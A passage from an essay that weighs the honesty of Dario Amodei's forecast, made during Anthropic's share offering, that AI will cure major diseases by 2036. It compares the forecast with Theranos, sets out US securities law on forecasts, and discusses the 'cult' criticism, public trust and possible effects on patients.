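Amodei was making a forecast, not claiming that Anthropic had cured anything. Everyone who watched the video knew that cancer still existed and could judge for themselves whether it would disappear by 2036. Making a forecast that turns out to be wrong can be honest, unlike selling a blood test you know doesn't work.

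A forecast does, however, imply that the speaker now believes it and has reasons for it. If Amodei privately thought there was a 10% chance of ending the four diseases in a decade, saying "will be" would misrepresent his opinion. Holmes's case included forecasts too. Prosecutors accused her of telling investors that Theranos would bring in more than $100 million in 2014 when she knew its revenue would be negligible. She testified that she had wanted to talk about what the company could do in one, five or ten years, but the jury convicted her.

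The evidence suggests that Amodei believes his forecast. He published most of it in October 2024, two years before the listing, and his father's death gives him a personal reason to care about faster cures. Anthropic was already raising money from private investors in 2024, so he had a financial interest then too. But he also gave several pages of reasons why the forecast might be wrong, which someone inventing a story to attract money would be unlikely to do.

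Amodei's sincerity is easier to defend than his grounds for the claim. He wrote in the 2024 essay that his predictions for particular diseases were not based on a rigorous method, yet the roadshow line is one of those predictions. He therefore gave investors the part of his forecast for which he had claimed the least support, and he worded it more confidently than before and left out the warning.

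Amodei also gains from being believed in ways unrelated to shares. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* quotes another of his essays, in which he asked that, if his predictions are correct, drug regulators prepare for treatments that work very well "out of the blue" and avoid "excessive skepticism". Such an interest is a good reason to ask for more evidence than one would from a disinterested scientist, though it doesn't make a forecast false.

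The comparison with Theranos is more useful for judging what AI companies say about the present. The founders' statement about faster trial reports describes a product people already use, and Novo Nordisk's experience supports at least the claim that it saves a lot of time. Anthropic has given no figures for its claim that medicines are reaching patients faster than ever. If that claim were untrue, making it would be closer to what Holmes did than the roadshow line is, though on a far smaller scale.

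Other enthusiasts have made similar claims. In August, people in Silicon Valley responded to news about a Moderna cancer vaccine by saying on X that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer called this "a huge stretch". Moderna had used machine learning to develop the vaccine, but human trials started in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and laboratory work had begun years earlier.

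### What does US law say about forecasts?

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some private lawsuits over forecasts. Investors generally can't win if the company labelled the forecast as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, so the Act does not protect the roadshow line. Ordinary rules against misleading investors apply instead, and a forecast doesn't break them merely by turning out wrong. Courts often reject claims over vague boasts, or over forecasts that came with specific warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves mistaken, but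 that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Amodei's "I think" makes the deadline sound like an opinion, but he left out the essay's warning about methodology, which is the kind of omission that *Omnicare* concerns. A lawsuit would still be difficult, because the essay has been public since 2024 and the founders' letter, which investors received during the same offering, said only that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases. A court might also doubt that a medical forecast mattered much to the value of a company that sells software.

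Investors who wait to see whether the forecast comes true will be too late to sue. Buyers in the offering have at most three years to sue over a misleading prospectus or similar sales material, and lawsuits for deliberate fraud must start within five. Those periods end in 2029 and 2031, years before Amodei's 2036 deadline. The law can punish him for misrepresenting what he believed or knew in November 2026, but investors have almost no legal remedy if he was just far too optimistic.

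### Do AI executives act like cult leaders?

Megan Fritts, a philosophy professor, made a broader criticism in a post that Marcus reproduced. She wrote that anyone who did not see Amodei and his peers as cult leaders was a fool. She accused them of running a "doomsday cult" and a "healing miracles cult" at the same time, along with cults of secret knowledge and of a messiah, and said that it had worked.

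d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, used the same word two weeks later, but he was more worried about the doom than the miracles. He argued that the company makes "pious claims" about preventing an AI catastrophe while its huge share sale and the speed of the technology bring one closer.

Fritts is right that the warnings and the promises support each other. If AI could either destroy humanity or cure its diseases, the few companies building it seem indispensable whether people care more about the danger or the cures.

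But a technology can be both dangerous and useful. Nuclear physics produced both the atomic bomb and better cancer treatments, and the scientists who said so were not cult leaders. Cult leaders also tend to demand obedience, but Business Insider reported that "people just argue with Dario" on Anthropic's internal message boards. That counts against Fritts's cult comparison, though The Washington Times cited it as a sign of bad management.

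Amodei had anticipated her complaint. In his 2024 essay he said he was often put off by AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he thought it dangerous to describe technological goals in religious terms. Two years later he promised investors "an age of miracles", which is the sort of language he had warned against, though it doesn't make him a cult leader.

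### What Amodei said in August

On 15 August 2026, twelve weeks before the video came out, Amodei wrote on X that promising that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people considered it deceptive. He called the industry's failure to deliver so far "totally on us", and thought only an actual cure would change people's minds.

He was right that curing cancer had become a cliché. Transformer described it as a nearly universal part of AI executives' message and quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in September 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. AI data centres worldwide already use an estimated 30 gigawatts, though almost none of that goes to cancer research.

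Amodei's November forecast doesn't contradict what he believed in August, because he had never said the promise was false. But he knew how it would sound, since he had told the public that words would no longer work before he repeated the promise to investors with a deadline. He may have thought that investors needed to hear his honest view of the company's future because they have to judge it. If so, they also needed to hear the conditions he gave in his essay.

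In August Amodei denied that his warnings had turned people against AI. "I do not agree that my messaging has been disproportionately negative," he wrote, and pointed to his 2024 essay. He attributed the distrust to decades of scepticism about corporations in general. This only partly explains the polling that Constantin cited. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Decades-old suspicion of corporations doesn't explain why concern about AI rose so much in a few years.

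It is also unclear whether results would be enough to win trust. An OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that the drug industry constantly produces advances and is still one of the least trusted industries. She thought people would also judge AI companies on things like their prices, their lobbying and who ends up with the power. An expensive cancer pill like daraxonrasib, for example, can make people angry even if it is a medical triumph.

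### Stating the benefits beside the risks

Amodei has long argued that people need to hear about both the dangers and the benefits of AI. He wrote in 2024 that fear motivates people but "it's not enough", and that they also need hope. In the video he added a commercial reason. A company has to manage the dangers well to earn a "license to operate" from society, which it would need to deliver the cures.

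In *Disease relics*, a short post written on the day the video came out, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) called this "the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach" he had seen. But he doubted that it would produce trust, because he thought too much "doom and gloom" would lead people to distrust every AI company. TechSpot was harsher and said that society probably wouldn't trust Anthropic even if it did cure cancer.

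Reece's objection is a problem for Amodei's strategy even if every warning is accurate. A customer who hears that AI could be catastrophic has no easy way to tell which company is handling it safely, and may decide to avoid all of them. Large medical promises don't help that customer choose either, since other AI companies make them too.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the November criticism. Amodei's debut remarks were more careful than the video, perhaps in response to the critics, or perhaps because he was reusing the more cautious wording of his essay.

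### What about patients?

More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer, and many others are living with one of the diseases Amodei named. None of the coverage of the video seems to include evidence that it harmed patients or gave them hope, though both are plausible. A person with early Alzheimer's might take comfort from the forecast, and another patient might put off a difficult treatment because they expect a cure.

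Theranos harmed people more directly than a forecast can. One woman testified at Holmes's trial that its test had wrongly indicated she was losing her pregnancy. A forecast can hurt patients only through decisions people make because of it, such as what to fund. The investor Jory Bell told Transformer that companies that take millions or billions of dollars on a promise to cure all disease could be "poisoning the well" if the cures don't appear. Disappointed investors might then abandon more modest projects that would have helped.

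Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allowed the world to approach AI more carefully, even if she lost her fertility as a result. Transformer quoted her in August, so she was not responding to the roadshow line. Someone who already has advanced cancer might choose differently.
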